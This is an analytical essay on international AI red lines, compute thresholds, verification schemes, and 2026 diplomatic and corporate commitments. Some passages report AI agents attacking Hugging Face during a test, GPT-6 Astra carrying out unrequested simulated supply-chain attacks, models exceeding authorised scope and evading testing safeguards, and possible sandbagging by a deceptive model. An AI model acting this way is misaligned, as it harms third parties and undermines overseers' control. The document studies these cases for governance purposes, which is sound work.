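In 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, under which AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China was among them, but the United States was not a member at the time. The recommendation is not binding and does not define either term, which probably made it easier to adopt. China was already building what it calls a social credit system, which includes blacklists that stop people who ignore court judgments from buying some plane tickets. Its government presumably did not think it was agreeing to give this up, and much of the system does not need AI.

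The EU's AI Act defines social scoring as evaluating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and then treating them badly either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. A bank can therefore refuse a loan to someone who did not repay the last one, but a benefits office probably cannot cut someone's housing support because of their social media posts. Lawyers could argue for years about whether car insurance is "unrelated" to a record of unpaid parking fines. The definition makes the ban enforceable in court, but two governments could not easily predict how each other's judges would rule in borderline cases.

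People who receive a low score usually see its effects but not the score. A single refusal proves little, since it may have an ordinary reason. Journalists can learn more by comparing many cases, such as applicants with similar finances but different social behaviour. A leaked document or a legal right to see one's own data can provide the remaining evidence.

Mass surveillance is harder both to define and to detect. The EU's AI Act prohibits particular practices rather than mass surveillance as a whole. One is the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack, and they normally need authorisation first. They may search recorded footage later, subject to conditions. The Act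 also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover much of what people fear from mass surveillance.

Those narrower prohibitions are clearer than the Global Call's wording because they describe specific actions. No particular number of cameras, people or hours of footage marks the point where surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance. A person walking past a camera cannot tell whether it is connected to facial recognition software or whether anyone keeps the results. People under surveillance in a well-run programme see no sign of it, whereas a user deceived by a chatbot can show the conversation to someone else. Journalists may still find purchase contracts or talk to former officials.

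### Ratings

The first row applies to the launch decision alone, since governments disagree about the rest of the command system.

| Line | Difference in kind | Mutual recognition | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans decide to use nuclear weapons | Strong: a launch that no human decided on is a crossing | Strong between the US and China, which published the same sentence | Weak: the evidence is in some of the most secret systems a state has |
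| No AI system attacks nuclear command systems on its own | Partial: an attack is a clear case, but spying may look like the start of one | Partial: experts from both countries propose it, but neither government has endorsed it | Partial: the victim may detect the attack but not whether a human ordered it |
| No weapon kills people without meaningful human control | Partial: a weapon that nobody supervises is a clear case, but control shrinks gradually | Weak: states have no agreed definition after more than a decade of talks | Weak: a strike seldom reveals who or what chose the target |
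| No AI system leads users to believe it is human | Partial: a false denial is a clear case, but silence depends on what is obvious | Partial: the EU requires disclosure, but governments have no common rule | Partial: anyone can question a chatbot, but may need company records to prove that it is one |
| No social scoring | Partial: punishing people in an unrelated part of life is a clear case, but "unrelated" and "disproportionate" need judgment | Weak: UNESCO's members endorsed a ban without defining it | Partial: people see the effects, but usually not the score |
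| No mass surveillance | Weak: "mass" only separates more from less | Weak: UNESCO's members left the term undefined, and the EU exempts national security | Weak: the people under surveillance may never notice |

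## Compute thresholds and the means of verification

Most proposed red lines concern abilities or decisions that outsiders cannot measure directly. A proxy line instead limits something measurable that stands in for the danger. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Beijing signatories put no figure on their compute threshold, but laws and draft treaties now contain several.

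### Why governments would count computation

Computation on this scale leaves physical traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, compares computing power with a developer's other inputs. Data and algorithms take up very little space, and electricity has many other uses. Advanced AI chips are more specialised, and training a leading model takes thousands of them for months.

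Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. A company would struggle to hide a project that needs large buildings, a great deal of power and hundreds of staff.

Developers also know in advance how much computation they will use. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that under the EU's AI Act, developers are expected to know before a model is complete whether it will exceed the threshold, because they have to allocate the chips beforehand. A company may not know that its model has crossed a capability line until someone tests it.

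### Thresholds in law and in draft treaties

The EU and California have both set compute thresholds by law, but neither prohibits training above them. As of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a report on each new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

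MIRI has drafted a treaty that would ban large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) includes a separate, lower limit on post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from its main dataset. *Article IV*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would require governments to report medium-sized runs before they begin and to hand over the training code.

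| Text | Threshold in operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer notifies the EU within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer publishes a report, and one with over $500 million in annual revenue also publishes how it manages catastrophic risks |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²² | Inspectors monitor the run |
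| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²³ for post-training | Ban |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Ban |

Other proposals combine these approaches. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a moratorium above one threshold and national regulation above a lower one. The forum post *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty under which a large run would trigger audits, and safety institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

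The thresholds are far enough apart to give opposite results for the same model. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's treaty would ban a new run of that size, but the run would fall below the EU and California thresholds. The result can also depend on which computation regulators count. California includes later fine-tuning, but its definition does not mention computation used to generate training data. A developer could use a large amount of computation to have an existing model write training data for a new one, and argue that only the new model's own training counts.

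MIRI's draft would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small secret cluster would be a slow way to break the ban. But they would pass 10²² operations in about a week, so inspectors would depend on the owners of small clusters to report their medium-sized runs.

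### A number that everyone can read

A compute threshold is a point on a continuous scale, so a model that took 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations to train is practically the same as one that took 0.99 × 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous system, and they chose a low limit as a precaution.

A power of ten gives governments a clear, shared reference point. The United States and China would understand "10²⁶ operations" in much the same way, but not "unduly" or "meaningful". If two governments had to guess each other's limit, they would be far more likely to match on 10²⁵ than on 3.7 × 10²⁵. However, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are all already in use or under discussion, and each government has a reason to favour the one that burdens its own companies least.

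An arbitrary threshold can work as a red line if everyone relies on the same measurement. Compute has no such shared measurement yet, because companies count their own computing operations.

### How better algorithms move the danger below the line

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount they need falls by a factor of *r* each year, training a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶/*r*ᵗ operations after *t* years. If *r* is 3, this is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below the EU's threshold. If *r* is 6, it is about 4.6 × 10²³, which is below even the threshold for MIRI's ban.

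Researchers disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold a year, which Scher and colleagues round to three. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and its figure includes gains from post-training.

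Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*,

where *k* is how much extra computation helps and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation shared a training recipe, and the average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

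That figure is very uncertain, mainly because each generation gives a different *k*. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold yearly fall and Llama 3.1 alone a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. After three years, the equivalent of 10²⁶ operations could be anywhere from 10²⁶ to about 8 × 10²⁰, and the lower figure is below every threshold in the table.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much of the measured algorithmic progress may have come from training runs growing about 4.1-fold a year, and less from a steady supply of new ideas. If new methods save more computation in larger runs, a limit on the size of runs would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the limit less effective over time.

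But averages can hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention like that might leave regulators very little time to respond, rather than the years they would have with a steady decline.

### Whether to keep changing the number

Regulators can revise a compute threshold when it becomes outdated. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that an international agency could lower a compute limit to make up for better algorithms. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, and California will review its definitions every year from 2027. One criterion for the California review is whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

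However, a threshold can serve two purposes that call for opposite revisions. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if it marks danger, while growing training runs are a reason to raise it if it marks the most advanced models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. Every revision would also give governments another chance to argue for the number that suits them.

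Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a schedule for lowering the limit. A tenfold cut every two years would match a yearly fall of about 3.2-fold. But a limit that began at 10²⁶ would reach 10²² after eight years, and 16 of today's H100s could exceed that limit in about a week. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if possible. Baker and colleagues also doubt that governments could hold back a given capability indefinitely, and see verification as a way to gain time to build defences.

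MIRI's draft addresses the erosion of the compute limit by restricting research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that monitored training runs used only approved methods. These restrictions might slow the erosion, but they would add a second red line that is much less salient than the compute limit. A method for training translation software with less compute might also help to train a general model, and officials would have to decide which papers are too useful for that purpose.

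### Six layers of verification

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, called for methods that would let states check each other's declarations of significant training runs. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software records and mechanisms on AI chips. Baker and colleagues describe in much more detail how such checks might work together. Their paper drew on 18 expert interviews and had not yet gone through formal peer review.

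Under one proposed scheme, companies would declare their large groups of chips and what they use them for. Inspectors would have to establish that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that declared data centres do no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A violator would exploit whichever of these conditions the inspectors were worst at checking, so excellent monitoring of known sites would achieve little if a government could build a secret one.

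Each of the six layers is meant to cover all four tasks.

| Layer | What it checks | What it assumes | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and models that the chips used | Owners, designers and manufacturers have not tampered with the chips | Chip makers offer early versions, but probably not secure enough ones |
| Network taps | Whether a sample of the data passing between chips fits the declared work | The taps see enough of the traffic and can read it | The devices and analysis need work, and the best versions need redesigned hardware |
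| Power and other physical sensors | Whether the chips' activity fits the declared work, which inspectors partly repeat | Inspectors can detect faked results, and small discrepancies are tolerable | The methods still have unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Enough people know, and at least one is willing to report | Governments could start soon |
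| Staff interviews | Whether employees' accounts are consistent | A group cannot lie convincingly | Governments could start soon |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Agencies can find evidence without the other side's help | Agencies already do similar work |

The chip features offer the closest view of what a company is doing. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have introduced or announced versions of a feature that lets two parties run a test without showing each other their data, and the AI Security Institute has used some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic. But security researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated similar features. If existing chips proved insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

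Network taps and sensors are separate devices, so governments could design them for security and add them to existing chips, but their measurements are imprecise. A company with about 32,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in a year at half speed. If the sensors were accurate to within 10 per cent, a secret run of 10²⁶ operations could fit inside the margin of error.

The verification layers that rely on people are the easiest to start, because many people work on large projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. However, a government could give a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and AI that automates research would reduce the number of people who know enough to report a violation. Intelligence agencies do not need the suspect's cooperation, but they may be unable to show other governments how they got their evidence,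 which makes a joint response less likely.

### Which red lines the layers could serve

All six layers suit a compute threshold, because Baker and colleagues designed them for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The layers suit most of the other proposed red lines less well.

A single copy of a model can run on too few chips for power sensors to detect. Chip features and network taps might still show that a company's model has stayed on approved machines, which would help verify compliance with the red line on replication until someone stole or published the weights. Power sensors would be more useful in a shutdown drill, where they could confirm that power use fell at every registered site.

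For a red line on self-improvement, the technical layers of verification could show how much computation a company uses for experiments, but probably not whether a person or an AI system chose them. Employees would know who or what chose them, so whistleblowers and interviews would be more informative, at least while the company still had enough employees.

Chip features could also prove that the model a company tested for weapons risks is the one it released, and that the model's training data contained no prohibited biological sequences. These proofs would not measure how much the model helps a novice, or reveal whether a deceptive model had deliberately done badly on the test.

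The verification layers would do little to verify limits on nuclear launch decisions, autonomous weapons or individual cyberattacks. These activities can involve small amounts of computing in secret places, and no government is likely to let a rival's inspectors interview its missile officers. Evidence of violations would have to come mainly from national intelligence and, for cyberattacks, from the victims. Verifying limits on impersonation and social scoring depends mostly on complaints from the public and whistleblowers inside companies.

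### When most alarms are false

Even a good detection method can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose inspectors check 200 data centres, 5 per cent of which are violating a treaty. Their method detects 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of compliant sites. It will flag 8 of the 10 violators and 19 of the 190 compliant sites, so only 8 of the 27 alarms, about 30 per cent, will be correct. If the treaty worked so well that only 1 per cent of sites violated it, about 7 per cent of alarms would be correct.

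This makes it hard to promise an automatic response. Governments that imposed sanctions after every alarm would punish more than twice as many compliant sites as violators, and would soon lose support for the treaty. An accused government could also reply, correctly on these figures, that the alarm was probably false. A state considering sanctions would then have good reason to doubt that its partners would join.

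If governments acted only when a second, independent check with the same error rates also raised an alarm, they would act against about 6.4 violators and 1.9 compliant sites on average, and the share of correct accusations would rise to about 77 per cent. However, they would miss 3.6 of the 10 violators instead of 2. Adding layers without requiring them to agree would instead produce more false alarms. Six independent layers that each wrongly flagged 10 per cent of compliant sites would together flag about 47 per cent of them (1 − 0.9⁶).

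The same problem affects attempts to detect self-improvement from the outside. Ho and colleagues tested a method that looks for sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. But when there was no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method never missed it, only about 23 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

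Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear evidence in steps. They could ask for an explanation, investigate the site more closely, demand more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases ask the operator to switch off the suspect chips during the investigation. Governments could also impose partial penalties, so that a violator could not gain a large advantage from many small, ambiguous violations. Schelling's example of a donor who cuts aid slightly after each misuse works in a similar way. Responding in steps suits a compute threshold because a training run that takes four months leaves time for a few weeks of investigation.

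Negotiators could reserve the strongest response for a refusal to allow an agreed inspection. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat such a refusal as a violation in itself. Every government would recognise a refusal without statistical interpretation, even if inspectors did not know what was inside the data centre.

### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025, a public statement proposed a much simpler line, a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed the statement. The ban would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable.

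This line is easier to explain than any compute threshold. A politician can tell voters that nobody should build a machine far more intelligent than all of them, and most will understand without knowing what a computing operation is. The line is also defined by the danger itself, so better algorithms would not make it out of date.

A red line at superintelligence is of little use to governments trying to stop short of it, because nobody can locate it in advance. A company planning a training run could sincerely say that it did not expect the result to be superintelligent, and critics could not prove otherwise. Afterwards, the company could point to one task at which people still did better. If the signatories' fears are justified, clear proof might also arrive too late, because once a system had escaped human control, sanctions on its developer could not make the system comply.

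The prohibition is also conditional. Governments could disagree about whether a scientific consensus was broad enough, and a government that wanted to resume development would have an incentive to fund scientists who thought it was safe.

Scher and colleagues' treaty shows what enforcing the ban on superintelligence might involve. It limits training and research as a proxy for the ability they want to prevent, and would prohibit new training runs the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which nobody regards as superintelligent. They deliberately set the limits low enough to stop well before the danger. But a government that supported the ban might still refuse to give up ordinary commercial models, so agreeing to ban superintelligence would not settle where the limit should be.

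Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), published during the UN General Assembly in September, asked countries to require licences before companies develop or release AI systems, and to halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Licensing would let governments intervene before anyone had built a superintelligent system. They would still need a rule for refusing a licence, because a compute threshold could only identify which applications to examine.

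### Ratings

The last row rates the rule on refusing inspections, which would support a compute limit but could not replace it.

| Line | Difference in kind | Mutual recognition | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above a stated amount of computation | Weak: any number only separates more from less, and better algorithms change what it means | Partial: a power of ten is easy to share, but laws and proposals use different ones and count differently | Partial: large runs leave physical traces, but the technical methods for checking them are not ready |
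| No development of superintelligence | Partial: a system far better than people at everything is a clear case, but nobody can mark the point in advance | Weak: the name is familiar, but governments have no shared test for what it covers | Weak: outsiders could not tell beforehand which training run would cross the line |
| No operator refuses an agreed inspection of an AI data centre | Strong: any refusal is a crossing | Partial: a refusal is easy to recognise, but governments have not agreed to the inspections | Strong: inspectors could report a refusal to every government at once |

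## Which lines governments and companies have accepted, and what followed a crossing

No government has yet agreed to international inspections of its AI data centres, but many have signed statements about AI that show how far they recognise the proposed red lines. AI companies have gone further and set limits for themselves. In 2026, one company reached a limit it had set, and another removed one.

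### Agreement on dangers

The same six areas of risk came up at all of the Global Call's workshops, which suggests a shared view. Participants could have read a list of examples beforehand, but that explains only part of the pattern. Mass manipulation and children's safety came up every time, although they were not on the list at launch. Nuclear command, mass surveillance and human impersonation were on the list, but none of them is among the six.

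However, the same campaign ran all six meetings, so the two new subjects could have spread from one country to the next through an agenda or a facilitator's summary. A better test would use different hosts and ask each group to write the exact wording of the line without seeing the others' drafts. The organisers could then apply each draft to a real case, such as the Hugging Face attack, and check whether the verdicts match.

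National laws suggest less agreement. A study of twenty middle-power jurisdictions, published in August 2026, found uneven coverage and more rules on use than on capability. This is unsurprising because a government can punish a local company or police force that misuses AI, but a country that imports its models can do little to stop a foreign developer from training a dangerous one. A single regulator can often enforce a limit on use alone, so international agreement is needed most for limits on capability, where these countries have done the least.

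### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a short appeal about the most advanced AI models (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It lists 22 original signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore.

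The signatories write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency and said that concerns from AI companies' own representatives had prompted the initiative.

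The signatories name no threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and that governments would still have to negotiate a threshold. Nuclear inspectors measure known materials against declared amounts, but nobody has agreed what an AI inspector would measure.

Even with a crude threshold, the meetings could be useful, because summoning every state at once would let each know that the others had been alerted too. An unnecessary meeting would also do much less harm than an unwarranted sanction, so the institution could tolerate some false alarms. But someone would need the power to call a meeting over the objections of the country whose company was under suspicion, and the signatories do not discuss this.

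Testing before release, as they request, would not have prevented the type of incident that worries them. They mention AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems. In the Hugging Face attack, this happened during a test, and OpenAI did not plan to release the main model involved.

The original signatories did not include the United States, China or Britain, which are home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's leading developers. The list stayed open and may have grown within days, since Global Times reported that week that more than 27 leaders had called for AI to remain under human control. Most of the countries that signed would give up relatively little under a limit on the most advanced models, so their signatures are weak evidence that countries with more to lose would accept one.

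*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and some large AI companies made a related pledge seven weeks later, on 9 November. In this pledge, which became known as the Paris declaration, they promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. The companies' participation is valuable because they hold most of the evidence. However, a company can keep a promise to test for a dangerous capability and still continue after finding it.

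### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China announced their own arrangement in September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. It consists of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are almost the same except for the name of the technology. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese text uses "AI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

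This could cause confusion because not everyone knows that the two words mean the same thing, and campaigners use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people. A later promise to control the risks of SI might therefore cover every chatbot, or only a system that does not exist yet.

It is also unclear what counts as an incident. Berkowitz notes that nobody outside the talks knows which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

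Suppose an American company discovers that its AI agents entered a Chinese university's network and left without copying anything. Telling China would reveal a security failure to a rival. If American officials think China would keep quiet about a similar case, they have a reason to keep quiet about this one, and then about a slightly worse one. A short list of events that the two countries must always report to each other would prevent this. It could include any AI agent entering a government network and any theft of a leading model's weights. Neither country would have to give up a capability to agree to this.

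Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describing American aims on 10 November, expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) adds that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, the main AI result Bessent reported was the unwritten understanding about human involvement in military decisions.

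In the interview where he described that understanding, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reports. A government that holds this view has little reason to accept limits that apply to both countries. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times before the summit, said that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

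### Three votes at the United Nations

In 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). In February 2026, it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (AP, 2026). In November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft about supporting the two bodies by only 79 votes to 57.

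The countries were voting on different things, so these figures do not by themselves show a collapse in support for international rules on AI. The November draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that its drafters also wanted to widen developing countries' access to the technology and prevent a few companies and states from monopolising it. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Both outlets report 42 abstentions.

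EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which gives 47 abstentions, summarises the objections:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Britain said the vote itself showed a lack of consensus.
- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before its substantive discussions had begun.
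- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed such reasons as tricks to delay important decisions. But Norway, Canada and Australia opposed the draft only two months after their leaders had signed the Call for Control, so they are very unlikely to have been voting against the idea of an international institution for AI. Voting in favour did not commit China to any limit on its own systems.

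The debate shows that many poorer countries judge AI governance by what it would allow them to have. Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in developing and governing AI. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue. To these governments, a limit on training compute or a ban on publishing a model's weights could look like a way for the leading countries to stay ahead. The Call for Control seems to have anticipated this concern, since it asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI."

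### How the end-of-2026 deadline stands

None of these texts comes close to the operational agreement on red lines that the Global Call wanted by the end of 2026. Nor do they achieve either of the more modest outcomes the organisers suggested for that date: a General Assembly resolution welcoming the lines or a ministerial statement opening treaty negotiations. The full Assembly is due to vote on the Russian draft in December, but the draft supports a panel and a dialogue and would not prohibit anything. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a framework within a year, so even he appears to be working to a later date than the campaign.

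The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which is older than the campaign, is still the clearest line that both leading AI powers have accepted in writing. The talks on autonomous weapons now run until 2028.

The heads of some 20 governments now discuss capability thresholds and verification. They cite recent incidents and warnings from scientists and executives as their reasons, and these probably did more to persuade them than the campaign's petition.

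### What happened when OpenAI reached "Critical"

Companies have written more exact limits than governments have. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines dangerous levels of ability and what the company will do at each one. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches Critical, the highest level in cybersecurity, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. This looks like a red line because it requires the company to stop when a model reaches a defined level of ability.

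The following sequence of events in 2026 comes from OpenAI's posts *Path to Astra* and *GPT-6 Astra* and from reports by Reuters, Axios and AFP.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls |
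| 18 August | Said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards good results, for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Named Astra its first Critical model |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days |

OpenAI justified the release mainly by saying it had restricted what most people could do with the model. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

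On a literal reading, OpenAI may well have kept to its framework, which required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did pause some of its work and tighten its controls. But it both wrote the condition and judged whether it had met it. By the time outsiders learned for certain that Astra was Critical, the company had decided that its safeguards were good enough, and it began the release two days later. A foreign government would have had almost no time to object.

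Nobody outside OpenAI can tell when Astra crossed the Critical line. OpenAI first raised the possibility on 7 August, but several experts had already told Fortune that the company might have reached Critical with the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. If they were right, OpenAI crossed the line weeks before the announcement.

The safeguards also left the ability in place. The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with the filters that block dangerous cyber requests switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install. The targets were outside its task and nobody had asked for the attack. The Next Web reports this figure, and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The release therefore depends on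 the filters working and on nobody getting around them. A strict capability line would have prohibited the model with or without filters.

OpenAI has given some weight to its own limits. The August pauses delayed its work at a time of intense competition. In September, after the Critical designation, the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Shelving the release was a bigger sacrifice than any the designation itself had led to, which suggests that OpenAI's judgment of a particular model mattered more than the name of the level it had reached.

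### Why Anthropic removed its promise to pause

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans to improve safety and on risk reports.

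Jared Kaplan makes a serious argument that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued. If a company that is two months ahead pauses for six months, a rival will lead for the last four, and that rival may be less careful.

If two companies adopt Anthropic's condition and are level, neither has a lead, so neither pauses, even if both would prefer to stop together. If one gets far ahead, only that company has to stop. The condition has no effect when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether the condition had been met, because they cannot see what each company has in its laboratory and may disagree about how large a "significant" lead is.

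The original promise was also an imperfect red line, since it depended on the word "adequate". OpenAI's 2025 framework was similarly flexible, allowing the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic at least changed its rule openly, but a company that revises a promise under competitive pressure makes its next one harder to rely on, just as Schelling's negotiator who retreats from 50 per cent to 49 leads the other side to expect further retreats.

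### Whether a clear line invites developers to its edge

Some critics object to drawing clear lines because companies then know exactly how far they can go. If governments prohibit models that score above 100 on a test of dangerous ability, a developer may aim just below 100 and sometimes exceed it. Suppose the results are normally distributed around the developer's target, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer that aims for 95 will cross the line about 16 per cent of the time, and one that aims for 90 about 2 per cent.

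Companies may work right up to a precise limit, so governments can set it well short of the danger or require companies to report when they come near it. A vague limit would be worse, because a bold company would interpret it generously while a cautious one held back. The objection to precise limits is also weaker when the line marks a difference in kind, such as whether a company's agent has broken into a computer, because the company cannot approach that line gradually as it could a maximum permitted score.

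### Whether an ignored line weakens the next one

A line that nobody enforces may also weaken later ones. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its partner is serious about a red line. A serious partner would respond to a crossing 90 per cent of the time, and an unserious one 20 per cent of the time. The government therefore puts the probability of a response at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, just above the 75 per cent that a state needed before it would join sanctions in the earlier example.

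Then someone crosses the line and the partner does nothing. The chance that the partner is serious falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.16), or one in three, and the chance that it will respond next time falls to about 43 per cent. The government would now stay out too, so a single ignored crossing could end the agreement.

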